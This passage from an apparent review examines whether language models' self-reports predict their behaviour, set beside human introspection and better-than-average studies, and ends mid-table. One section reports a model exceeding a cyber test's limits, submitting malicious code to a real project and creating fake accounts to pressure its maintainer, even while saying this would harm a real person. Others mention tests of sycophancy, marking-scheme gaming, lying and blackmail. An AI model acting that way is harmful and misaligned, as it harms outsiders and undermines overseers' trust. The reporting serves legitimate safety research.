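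In the data on people, questionnaire answers helped predict which replies a person identified with, so the replies were not simply a bad measure of values. A weakness of the method is that it measures the probability of a ready-made reply, which isn't quite the same as what a model writes freely.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) let 25 models write their own replies. They turned 155 questionnaire statements into claims about the advice a model gives. For example, a statement about thinking before acting became one about recommending that people think before acting. They then wrote more than 2,000 dilemmas, each with one course of action that fitted the statement and one that went against it. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten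 people consulted preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

To compare advice with self-reports, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only dilemmas on which people were divided, since a model might reasonably depart from its general tendency when one answer is clearly right. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This gap does not establish that the models underreported their impulsiveness, because recommending the impulsive option in half the dilemmas is not equivalent to the middle of a rating scale, and the rate also depends on how attractive the dilemmas make that option. The finding that self-reports often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice is more secure. Testing whether models describe themselves too favourably on average, as with inflated claims of altruism,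 requires a different method, which a later section describes.

### Narrow questions and a shared conversation

The strongest contrary evidence comes from some of the same researchers who found that Big Five scores predict so little. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above about .20 with a specific action, while intentions correlated at about .47 in one large review. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore replaced statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with narrow ones such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". They tested 11 models on four tasks, giving each task either in the same conversation as the questions or in a new one, where the model could not see its earlier answers.

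| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Stability of self-report | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

The last two columns show how well each measure in one arrangement matched the same measure in the other. In the same conversation, the first three tasks had an average correlation of .40, which is within the range for human intentions. Big Five scores had correlations of .07 at best under the same conditions, so it matters a great deal how specific the question is.

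These correlations compare each model with itself, whereas Contreras compared different models. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model under 54 settings, varying the temperature, random seed, hidden instructions and version of the questions. A high correlation means that in settings where a model's stated intention was stronger, its behaviour tended to follow that intention more. It doesn't mean that models that describe themselves as more honest than others really are. Both findings can therefore be true, and someone choosing between two chatbots based on their self-descriptions needs Contreras's comparison.

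The questions may also have changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict. Some versions asked about a cautious policy and others about an adventurous one. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just been asked to evaluate. In the same way, a shopper who has just answered questions about healthy eating may buy more fruit.

Separating the conversations removes that influence, and the results then depend on the task. Most of the honesty correlation remained. The sycophancy correlation disappeared because the models' behaviour changed, while they described their intentions in much the same way as before. Their behaviour was unrelated to their behaviour in the shared conversation, and Qwen 235B's almost reversed (−.96). The risk-taking correlation was weak in both arrangements.

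On the stereotype task, models consistently stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes in the settings where they went on to produce more of them. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it, and they count the result as agreeing with theory. But a reader who takes the self-reports at face value would be misled more than if there were no correlation, because they would expect fewer stereotypes where the models produced more.

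Across all four tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more stable but did not restore the correlation for any of the other nine. A chatbot that says it will challenge the user's mistakes may well be more likely to do so later in the same conversation, but for most of these models that statement would be poor evidence of how they will behave in a different one.

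### Visible traits and valued traits

The self-other knowledge asymmetry model, described in the previous section, predicts that people judge themselves fairly well on visible, neutral traits, but less accurately than others do on visible traits they value highly. Chatbots may have no wishes or fears to distort their judgment, but post-training rewards some self-descriptions over others, which could have a similar effect.

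Contreras's results partly fit this prediction. Self-reports were most accurate for verbosity, which is easy to see and fairly neutral. They were useless for guardedness, which is also easy to see but matters much more to developers. Contreras suggests that models may have learned to describe their caution in an approved way, regardless of how cautious they are. This is a reasonable guess, but Contreras didn't measure how much training rewards each trait, and five traits are too few to separate the effects of visibility and value.

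Other results fit less well. Self-reports hardly predicted the number of words in a reply, the most visible quantity in the study. Honesty is surely as prized as any trait in a chatbot, yet in Kocielnik and colleagues' study its positive correlation held up best in a new conversation.

Visibility may help chatbots less because a chatbot may not be able to see behaviour that is visible to others. A person can remember talking too long at dinner, but a model answering a questionnaire in a new conversation has no earlier replies to look back on unless its developers have given it a memory. Its answer may draw on what it learned about AI assistants in general. The next section uses generic-subject questions to test this.

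### A judgement that did not govern the act

Companies now give AI agents work that is very different from questionnaires and card games, and a case from July 2026 involved more serious behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The test allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended limits in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

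The model had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack by recreating the situation without internet access. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added facts to that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

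After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models they compared also frequently attacked after the same kind of additions, although these models said when asked that attacking would cause harm. The exception, Opus 5.5, may have refrained partly because it suspected a test. The gap between what the models said and what they did also depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

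This differs from a failed self-prediction, in which a model says that it wouldn't attack and then does. Here the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer and the rules, and its answers matched the information it had been given. Those answers didn't predict its behaviour, just as a student who says that copying homework is cheating hasn't said whether she copies. A reader might naturally infer from "this would harm a real person" that the model won't do it, but in these runs that inference was wrong.

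It is also unclear whether the model was acting against a judgement it held at the time. While working, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such files too. In many other attacks, it never considered possible harm. The direct question may have prompted a judgement that played no part in the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but testing this would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

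## Checking whether the report is about the model that gives it

A self-report can be accurate without showing any self-knowledge. A student who says "I leave revision to the last minute" is probably right, but a stranger who knew only that she was a student might have guessed the same. A chatbot that admits to inventing references may likewise be repeating something true of chatbots in general. Such a report doesn't help anyone choose between two chatbots, because either would give it. To find out whether a report draws on more than general knowledge, a researcher can ask a stranger the same question about the speaker and see whether the speaker answers more accurately.

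### Observers who guessed as well as the participants

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, used this comparison to study how well people know the causes of their own behaviour. In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did quick tasks such as naming a detergent. Some had learned the pair "ocean-moon", which the researchers hoped would bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such pairs, learning the pair raised the share of students who gave the target word from 10% to 20%.

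When the researchers asked students why they had said Tide, the students answered that it was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall the pairs. When the researchers asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. But these answers didn't match the pairs' actual influence. For some target words, nobody reported an effect. For another, the number of students who reported an effect was more than twice the number the pairs had actually influenced.

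In another experiment, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer".

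Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, as they would for somebody else's choice, rather than looking inward. If so, people who took no part should give the same answers. The researchers described the word-pair experiment to outside observers and asked which cues would work. The observers' guesses correlated positively with the students' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects.

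In a further experiment, Nisbett and Bellows made the comparison in more detail. Participants read a long job application from a woman who wanted to work as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether she was attractive, whether she had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants judged her on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each judgement. Observers never saw the application and only answered questions such as how much a person's attractiveness would affect their liking for her.

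| Judgement | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | .89 | −.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | .84 | .14 |
| How flexible she would be | .77 | .11 |
| How intelligent she was | .99 | .94 |

Participants accurately reported what had affected their judgement of her intelligence, but the observers guessed just as accurately (.98), because it is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem clever. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a highly accurate report is no evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

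Nisbett and Wilson also proposed a version of this check that needs no observers. Earlier studies had asked stockbrokers how much weight they gave to each fact about a company, and their answers partly matched the weights behind their actual judgements. But stockbrokers learn these weights in training, so Nisbett and Wilson suggested also asking them what weights the average stockbroker uses. If those answers predict a broker's judgements equally well, his account of his own weights adds nothing. Researchers now ask language models almost the same question.

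### Objections to the experiments

On the word pairs, and on three of the four judgements about the job applicant, participants and observers both did badly. A tie between two groups who are both wrong doesn't show that people lack an advantage in easier cases. Nisbett and Wilson chose their situations because they expected people to be wrong about them, although they admit that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. On the intelligence judgement, both groups were nearly perfect, which left participants little room to do better than observers.

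The job-application experiment also compared only averages. Suppose the applicant's good looks made one reader like her more and another like her less, and both readers reported this correctly. The two effects would cancel in the average, and so would the two reports. The experiment could test whether readers knew what influences people in general, but not whether each reader knew what had influenced their own judgment. Each correlation was also calculated from only five details.

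Some of the reasons participants gave may also have been partly true. The cues raised the share of target words from 10% to 20%, so about half of the students who saw a cue and gave its target would have given it anyway. For them, "my mother uses it" may be the right explanation. Nisbett and Wilson accept that a cue may have been only one of several causes, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

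People might also explain their decisions more accurately if they paid attention to how they were deciding. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) draws on later psychological theory to suggest that people can report causes accurately when they process information "mindfully". This is compatible with the original experiments, in which people were asked about quick decisions only after they had made them. Nisbett and Wilson state that their results don't show that people could never be accurate.

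Finally, the experiments concern only the causes of judgements and behaviour. A shopper who can't say why she preferred the fourth pair of stockings can still know that she preferred it. Nisbett and Wilson say that people have direct access to a great deal of private knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. The experiments are good evidence against taking a person's stated reasons at face value, but they hardly bear on the student's report that she was nervous during her quiz.

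### Knowing people and knowing this person

The job-application experiment couldn't separate two kinds of knowledge, which personality researchers call normative accuracy and distinctive accuracy. Normative accuracy is knowing what people are like on average, and distinctive accuracy is knowing how a particular person differs from that average. In this invented example, Mia estimates how many minutes a day she spends on four activities.

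| | Phone | Reading | Exercise | Singing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 180 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Mia's estimate for herself | 200 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Mia's actual time | 150 | 60 | 20 | 10 |

Mia's estimates correlate .95 with her actual times, but this doesn't show that she knows herself well. Most people spend far more time on their phones than singing, so anyone could have predicted that she does too. To measure distinctive accuracy, a researcher subtracts the average person's figure for each activity from both her estimate and her actual time. Mia thinks she uses her phone 20 minutes more than average, but she uses it 30 minutes less. She thinks she reads less than average, but she reads twice as much as the average person. After the subtraction, the correlation is −.95.

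The raw correlation combines both kinds of accuracy, and the normative part can easily make up most of it. Tenney and colleagues avoided this problem by testing whether each student they recorded knew which things he or she did unusually often.

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about AI assistants, so it could have high normative accuracy about them and no distinctive accuracy about itself. Researchers can control for this by also asking the model the same question about AI assistants in general (a generic-subject question), as Nisbett and Wilson proposed for stockbrokers.

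### Twelve models predict their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar built their study around this control. They used nine tests of behaviour, of which seven covered giving in to pushback, exam accuracy, gaming a marking scheme, discriminatory decisions, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and blackmail and similar acts by AI agents. The other two used a simulated airline help desk to measure how often the model broke company policy and how often it passed the customer on to a human. The twelve models came from six companies. Six of the models were small or medium-sized, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted once with step-by-step reasoning on and once with it off.

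Each test measured the behaviour in several situations, such as the exam subjects in the pushback test described earlier. The model predicted how often it would show the behaviour in each situation, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the measured rates. A good score therefore required predicting in which situations the behaviour was more or less common. The table gives averages over all models and tests.

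| Basis of the prediction | Who the question was about | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | .04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | .16 |
| The exact test questions | The model itself | .24 |
| The exact test questions | AI agents in general | .28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each answering about itself | .35 |
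| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody was asked | .53 |

The models' predictions about themselves were almost useless when they had only a description to go on, as when a user asks a chatbot what it would do. Their predictions were much better when they saw the exact questions. But they did just as well when asked to predict what AI agents in general would do, and the slight advantage of asking that way could easily be chance.

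Other models' answers about themselves did better still, although part of this may come from averaging several models' answers. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated .27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and .25 with the behaviour of the others. If the answers had drawn on self-knowledge, the first correlation should have been clearly higher.

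Blandfort and Pawar also showed models a record of their own measured behaviour in other situations. This raised the correlation for self-prediction to .19, but a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached .28 with the same record. Because a stronger model might be better at reading records, the researchers had six models each read the records of all six. On average, the models predicted no better from their own records (.24) than from the others' (.25).

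Self-reports from more powerful models weren't detectably more accurate either. On the four tests that allowed the comparison, the correlation for simple self-reports was only .02 higher for the leading models than for the smaller ones. But with so few models, the true improvement could be as large as about .17.

The researchers wrote down 13 expected outcomes before scoring the final data. Nine came out as expected and one partly did. One of the failures concerned models' knowledge of their own exam accuracy and tool misuse. Models had seemed to have some special knowledge of both in the earlier data, but this advantage disappeared in the final data, which is a reason not to read much into small positive results.

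### How much there was to know

Noise in the measured rates limits how high a correlation any prediction could reach, so .24 is less low than it sounds. Suppose a model gives in on 30% of questions in some subject. In a sample of 20 questions, it would give in on six on average, but quite often on four or eight by chance. Two subjects with slightly different true rates can therefore easily rank in the wrong order.

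Blandfort and Pawar estimated this limit, called the noise ceiling, by simulating each measurement many times and checking how well two simulated runs agreed. If two runs correlate at .64, the true rates would correlate with either run at √.64, or .80. They left out any combination of model and test whose ceiling was below about .71. In the remaining cases, self-predictions based on the exact questions typically reached about 27% of the ceiling, so noise can't explain most of the shortfall.

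Low distinctive accuracy is also unsurprising where models hardly differ. If every model finds law harder than geography, then perfect self-knowledge and perfect general knowledge lead to nearly the same predictions, and a tie between the two questions means little. The researchers therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each test was specific to a model:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average behaviour ÷ noise ceiling)²

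If a model's rates correlate .60 with the other models' average and the ceiling is .80, the specific share is 1 − (.60/.80)², or about .44. The average share was about .04 for exam accuracy, about .10 for gaming a marking scheme, .76 for discriminatory decisions, and about .97 for airline policy.

The discrimination test is probably the most informative of the nine, because models differed greatly on it, it had 33 situations, and the models saw everything relevant before predicting. Questions about the model itself and questions about AI agents in general both gave a correlation of .26. The airline tests are harder to interpret. Questions about the model itself did somewhat better than questions about agents in general (.11 against −.09 for breaking policy, and .22 against .02 for passing customers on), but each model had only seven situations and had to predict a long conversation from its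 opening. Other models' answers about themselves did about as well, at .24 and .21, which would be odd if the advantage came from self-knowledge.

One result hinted that the self-predictions were partly specific to the model giving them. Self-predictions based on the exact questions still correlated with behaviour at .12 after controlling for other models' behaviour, mostly because of the discrimination and pushback tests. This may reflect a little self-knowledge. It may also come from careful reading of the questions, which could reveal something the other models' average didn't capture.

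### Taking "you" out of the question

Blandfort and Pawar found that generic questions about AI agents gave nearly the same correlations as questions about the model itself, even when "you" never appeared before the final question. They rewrote the surrounding text this way for six models because the earlier version described the situation using "you", so a model asked the generic question might have imagined itself there and reported the result as a fact about AI agents. When models saw the exact test questions, the correlations were .37 for questions about the model itself and .38 for generic ones. When they saw only a description, the correlations were .07 and .06.

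Models tended to answer the question about themselves with a policy, such as "I would not", and a rate of exactly zero, but the same models tended to estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. In the original wording with only a description, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers to the generic question, which differed only in its subject. First-person answers also tend to flatter the model, which a later section covers.

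In a test by Blandfort and Pawar, a chatbot's claim to be unlike other chatbots was no evidence that it was, even though a statement such as "most assistants would give in here, but I rarely do" seems to claim something specific. They compared the difference between each model's answers about itself and about other assistants with how far its behaviour departed from the other models' average. Across four versions of the comparison, the correlations ran from −.03 to .05, and all were compatible with zero.

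Someone with a single self-report can use the same control by opening a new conversation and asking how often a typical AI assistant would do what the report describes. If the answer is similar, the report may still be true, but there is no reason to think it is about this chatbot in particular. If the answer is different, they need to check the difference against the chatbot's behaviour before treating it as evidence.

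### Models trained to predict themselves

Models can do better than this after special training. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave a model short prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence to complete, and recorded simple properties of its replies, such as the second character or whether the model chose the option that brought in more money. They then trained the model on 30,000 examples to predict such properties from the prompt, without first writing the reply. They also trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on kinds of prompt that were in neither training set.

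Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts, predicted Llama's replies correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own replies with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage doesn't come from one model being better at the task. More training didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's predictions of Llama hardly improved after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%.

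After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues also changed that behaviour by training it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

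The researchers suggest that the model simulates its own reply. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it would begin to compute the next word, perhaps "Fuji", and then read off the second letter. This would explain why only that model has the advantage, because another model would compute a different word. It would also fit an observation by Blandfort and Pawar. When models predicted how other, named models would do on particular exam questions, their predictions matched their own results (.28) better than the named model's (.21). They had apparently predicted the other model's answer by working out their own. However, this pattern came from the earlier data, where the apparent self-knowledge later failed to hold up.

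If models predict their replies by simulating them, they should have trouble when a reply is long. Trained models did have trouble, failing to beat simple guessing when they had to predict the length of a reply, the tone of a film review or the name of the main character in a story. Training also didn't consistently improve their results on broader tests of self-knowledge.

One negative result is the most relevant to the chatbot's claim that it keeps a correct answer when someone objects. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change an answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing, but GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. Llama's predictions were useful, but they showed no privileged access to this tendency.

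### Models that describe habits they were trained into

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in a particular way, such as writing code with security flaws, and then asked the models to describe themselves. A model trained on insecure code could say "The code I write is insecure", even though the researchers had not trained it to describe this habit.

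General knowledge of AI assistants would not produce that answer, because most assistants try to write secure code. The report therefore seems to contain distinctive information about this model, which Blandfort and Pawar's models failed to provide about themselves. But it isn't necessarily introspection. Someone who had read the training examples could also have described the habit, and Binder and colleagues don't count a fact as introspective if another model could infer it from the training data. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, propose another possible source. The text the model first learned from may already have linked insecure code with people talking about writing dangerous code, so training the model on insecure code could have made such talk more likely.

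A self-report can be specific to the model that gives it when training has instilled a strong and unusual habit in that model. This helps less with an ordinary chatbot, which differs from its competitors in subtler ways.

### What counts as a fair outsider

Song and colleagues also question Binder and colleagues' comparison. Llama and GPT-4o differ in their design and training text, so each might learn to predict its own behaviour more easily than the other's. Training each model to predict the other doesn't remove this problem, because the predictor differs from its target in both cases. A fairer comparison would use a second model almost identical to the one it predicts.

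Song and colleagues built their own test around such pairs, using 21 open models with no extra training. A language model gives every sentence a probability, and researchers can read these probabilities directly from an open model to see, without asking it, whether it treats "The cats sleep" as more likely than "The cats sleeps". They can then ask the model which sentence is better English, and compare its answers with its probabilities over many pairs of sentences.

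If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match a closely related model's. Some of the related models differed only in the random numbers used to initialize them before training. The researchers focused on 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed at least slightly, because all the models give the same answer on easy pairs. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but there was no further advantage for the model's own probabilities. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was also weak, never exceeding .25.

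They repeated the test with a simpler task, choosing which of two words better continued a text, and got the same result. Some texts were strings of random words, so the models could not agree just because they all knew the correct answer. The models were generally good at both tasks, so they had not misunderstood the questions. But they seem to have judged grammar and likely words from general knowledge of the language, rather than from the probabilities they use to generate text.

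This is good evidence about open models that weren't trained to predict themselves, but it doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models were. Song and colleagues accept that larger, closed models might also do better. Repeating Binder and colleagues' experiment with near-identical models as the outsiders would separate the two explanations. The answer would matter less for reading self-reports than for theories of introspection. If only a near-identical model can predict a model as well as it predicts itself, its self-report is still more informative than an unrelated model's guess.

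In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and the same two colleagues, joined by Lederman, later tested whether models can report their temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. Comșa and Shanahan had used this kind of report as an example of introspection. Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. They varied both the temperature and the kind of sentence they asked for, which was factual, "crazy" or unspecified.

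The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They were judging the style of the sentence, which the user had chosen. The researchers then gave the sentences to other models, along with a description of the request that had produced each one. The models that had written the sentences judged the temperature no better than the other models did. But neither group did better than chance, so the same objection applies to this tie as to some of Nisbett and Wilson's. The result shows that the reports were unreliable, but it's a weak test of whether a model could ever judge the temperature of its own sentences better than other models can.

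### One reply and a general tendency

Much of the disagreement comes from asking models different kinds of questions. Binder and colleagues' successes concern one short reply to a prompt the model can see, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations. Similarly, a person can usually say what word she is about to speak, but she would have to count to know how often she says "um".

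Blandfort and Pawar suggest a similar reason for the difference in models. A reply to one prompt forms inside the network as it processes that prompt, so training can teach the model to report it. How often a model gives in across hundreds of conversations isn't present in the network's activity at any one moment, so the model has nothing comparable to report. This explanation fits the results, including the failures with long replies, but nobody has yet confirmed it by looking inside the models.

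How well a model predicts itself also depends on its training. Before their special training, Binder and colleagues' models predicted their own behavior about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Blandfort and Pawar point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. They therefore tried to teach four models to keep track of how much more readily each one endorses a statement when that means answering "yes" rather than "no".

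All four models improved on kinds of question they had not seen in training. For example, the correlation between DeepSeek V4 Flash's self-reports and its behaviour rose from −.17 to .72. But the training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to describe. Llama's behaviour changed most, and its self-reports partly described how it had behaved before training. Correcting this would take another round of measurement and training, which could change the behaviour again.

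The improvement also spread very little to other behaviour. On the discrimination test, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by .41. About .29 of this remained after allowing for the fact that Gemma had become more like other models, and so easier for anyone to predict. When the researchers instead trained Llama to predict single replies, as Binder and colleagues had done, no improvement remained after the same adjustment, so the training had not taught Llama about its general tendencies.

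The chatbot's claim to keep a correct answer under pressure describes a general tendency, and ordinary training gives the chatbot no practice at judging such tendencies. The claim is best read as a guess about AI assistants in general until the chatbot's behaviour shows otherwise. A chatbot that could look up records of its past conversations might describe itself much more accurately. But in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, another model with the same records did at least as well, so anyone who had those records wouldn't need to ask the chatbot.

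## Why people rate themselves above average

Self-reports can put people in the right order and still be too high on average. When the student says "I'm good at geography", she probably means she is better at it than most people. Often far more than half of a group rate themselves this way, which is called the better-than-average effect. If 80 people out of 100 place themselves in the top half, at least 30 of them are wrong, but the figure doesn't show which ones, and the student may not be one of them.

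### Four ways of asking

Researchers measure the effect in four ways, which Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, describe as follows.

| Method | What the participant does | What counts as the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Compares herself with the average person on one scale, from "much less" to "much more" | An average answer on the favourable side of the midpoint |
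| Indirect | Rates herself and the average person separately | A better average rating for the self |
| Forced choice | Says whether she is above or below average | More than half say "above" |
| Percentile | Estimates what percentage of people she equals or beats | An average answer above 50 |

The first three methods share a weakness, because most people really can be above average. Suppose nine drivers have never had an accident and a tenth has had ten. The average is one accident each, so nine of the ten are better than average and would be right to say so. This can happen when a few extreme cases on one side skew the distribution. The percentile method avoids the problem because people estimate their rank instead. No more than half of a group can be above its median, the person in the middle, however skewed the distribution is.

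The best-known percentile study is Svenson's 1981 study of drivers. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues repeated it with 1,203 Americans in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (2023). Some participants used Svenson's scale, which divides drivers into ten bands from the bottom 10% to the top 10%. Of these, 93% placed themselves in the upper half for safety and 91% for skill.

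Svenson's bands had no middle option. Participants in another study used a version with an added "50% (average)", and about 15% chose it for skill. With that option, 78% put themselves above the middle for skill, though 91% still did for safety. These participants compared themselves with drivers in their own state, not with each other, so more than half could in principle have been right. Svenson's participants did compare themselves with each other, and 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes thought they were safer than the median driver.

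### How large the effect is

Zell and colleagues combined 124 articles, with 291 separate samples and 965,307 people. They expressed the size of the effect as

dz = (average rating − midpoint of the scale) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

Drivers in Koppel and colleagues' study rated their safety at a mean of 5.50 on a seven-point scale with 4 as "average", with a standard deviation of 1.08. Dividing the distance from the midpoint by the standard deviation gives (5.50 − 4) ÷ 1.08, or about 1.39. The indirect method uses the difference between the two ratings instead of the distance from the midpoint.

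Across all the samples, the average dz was 0.78. If ratings follow a bell curve, nearly four in five are on the favourable side of the midpoint. An effect of 0.78 is large for social psychology, where the typical effect is about 0.43. But dz is expressed relative to the spread of the ratings, so it doesn't measure how far people overrate their actual ability. If everybody marked a point just above the middle, dz would be enormous even though each person had claimed to be only slightly better than average.

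| Type of study | Samples | Average dz |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 120 | 0.91 |
| Indirect | 102 | 0.70 |
| Forced choice | 7 | 1.00 |
| Percentile | 45 | 0.62 |
| Personality traits | 164 | 0.89 |
| Abilities | 65 | 0.51 |

The percentile method gives the smallest estimate, which suggests that some of the other estimates are inflated. The effect for abilities is equivalent to about 70% of ratings falling above the midpoint, compared with about 81% for traits. So a claim to be kinder than most people deserves more suspicion than a claim to be better than most at arithmetic.

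Five samples supplied about 920,000 of the participants, but the estimate was also 0.78 without them. Journals may have preferred studies that found an effect, though most of Zell and colleagues' checks suggest that this made little difference. But under their most pessimistic assumption, the overall estimate fell to 0.50, the percentile estimate to 0.21 and the estimate for abilities to 0.09. The evidence that people overplace themselves on abilities is therefore less secure than a reader might conclude from the overall estimate of 0.78.

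The effect also varied across samples far more than chance would explain. Based on the reported variation, the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 1.8. Subtracting a standard amount from everyone's self-rating would therefore be a poor correction, even for a whole group.

### Five explanations

Psychologists have proposed several causes, which lead to different predictions.

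| Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| People want to think well of themselves | The effect grows on traits they value and after a blow to their pride |
| They give their own case too much weight | They rate themselves above average on skills most people have, and below average on skills most people lack |
| The question puts the self in focus | The effect shrinks if the question asks how the average person compares with them |
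| Any individual looks better than a group | They also rate friends and strangers above average |
| Vague traits allow a flattering definition | The effect shrinks on precisely defined skills |

Several results favour the first explanation. In one experiment that Zell and colleagues review, people who had just received bad news about their intelligence rated themselves further above average than people who had received no news. The effect also varies with what a culture values. In three cross-cultural samples, European Americans showed a much larger effect than East Asians on traits such as independence (1.20 against 0.41), but not on traits such as loyalty, which East Asian cultures prize (0.96 against 1.03).

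The most telling result comes from an experiment in which people rated themselves and researchers later showed them those same ratings, presented as the average person's. The participants still rated themselves higher than this average. Knowing too little about other people can't explain the result, because the researchers had told them where the average person stood.

This evidence doesn't prove that the motive is vanity, because people also look for information that confirms what they already believe about themselves. Someone who is sure she is clever may respond to a bad result by recalling her successes, whether or not she enjoys feeling superior. Zell and colleagues accept that both processes may contribute.

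The effect is also smaller when people are asked "How honest is the average person compared with you?" than when they are asked "How honest are you compared with the average person?" But it is still 0.70 when people rate themselves and the average person on separate scales, where neither is the focus of a comparison. People also rate their partners, their children and even randomly chosen strangers above average. A general preference for individuals over groups doesn't fully explain the effect, though, because people rate themselves above particular individuals too.

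When a trait is vaguely defined, everyone could be right to rate themselves above average. A cautious driver may think good driving means never speeding, while a fast driver thinks it means quick reactions, and each may be above average by his own standard. The effect is larger for traits that are vague, abstract or hard to check. Vague definitions would also help explain why the effect differs between traits and abilities. A listener can easily reduce the ambiguity by asking what the speaker means by the word.

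Experiments on cognitive load, in which researchers give people something else to think about while they answer, have been less decisive. People still rate themselves above average under load, which Zell and colleagues count as evidence against explanations that require careful thought about oneself and others. But Kruger found that load made people's errors larger, as one would expect if they start from their own ability and need effort to adjust for everyone else's.

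### Skills on which people rate themselves below average

If people only wanted to feel superior, they would rate themselves above average on every skill worth having. In 1999, Kruger asked 37 Cornell University students to estimate their percentile rank on eight skills, four easy and four hard. *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman, 2022) repeated the study online with 240 American adults, using the original questions.

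| Skill | Average percentile, 1999 | Average percentile, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| Driving | 65.4 | 65.2 |
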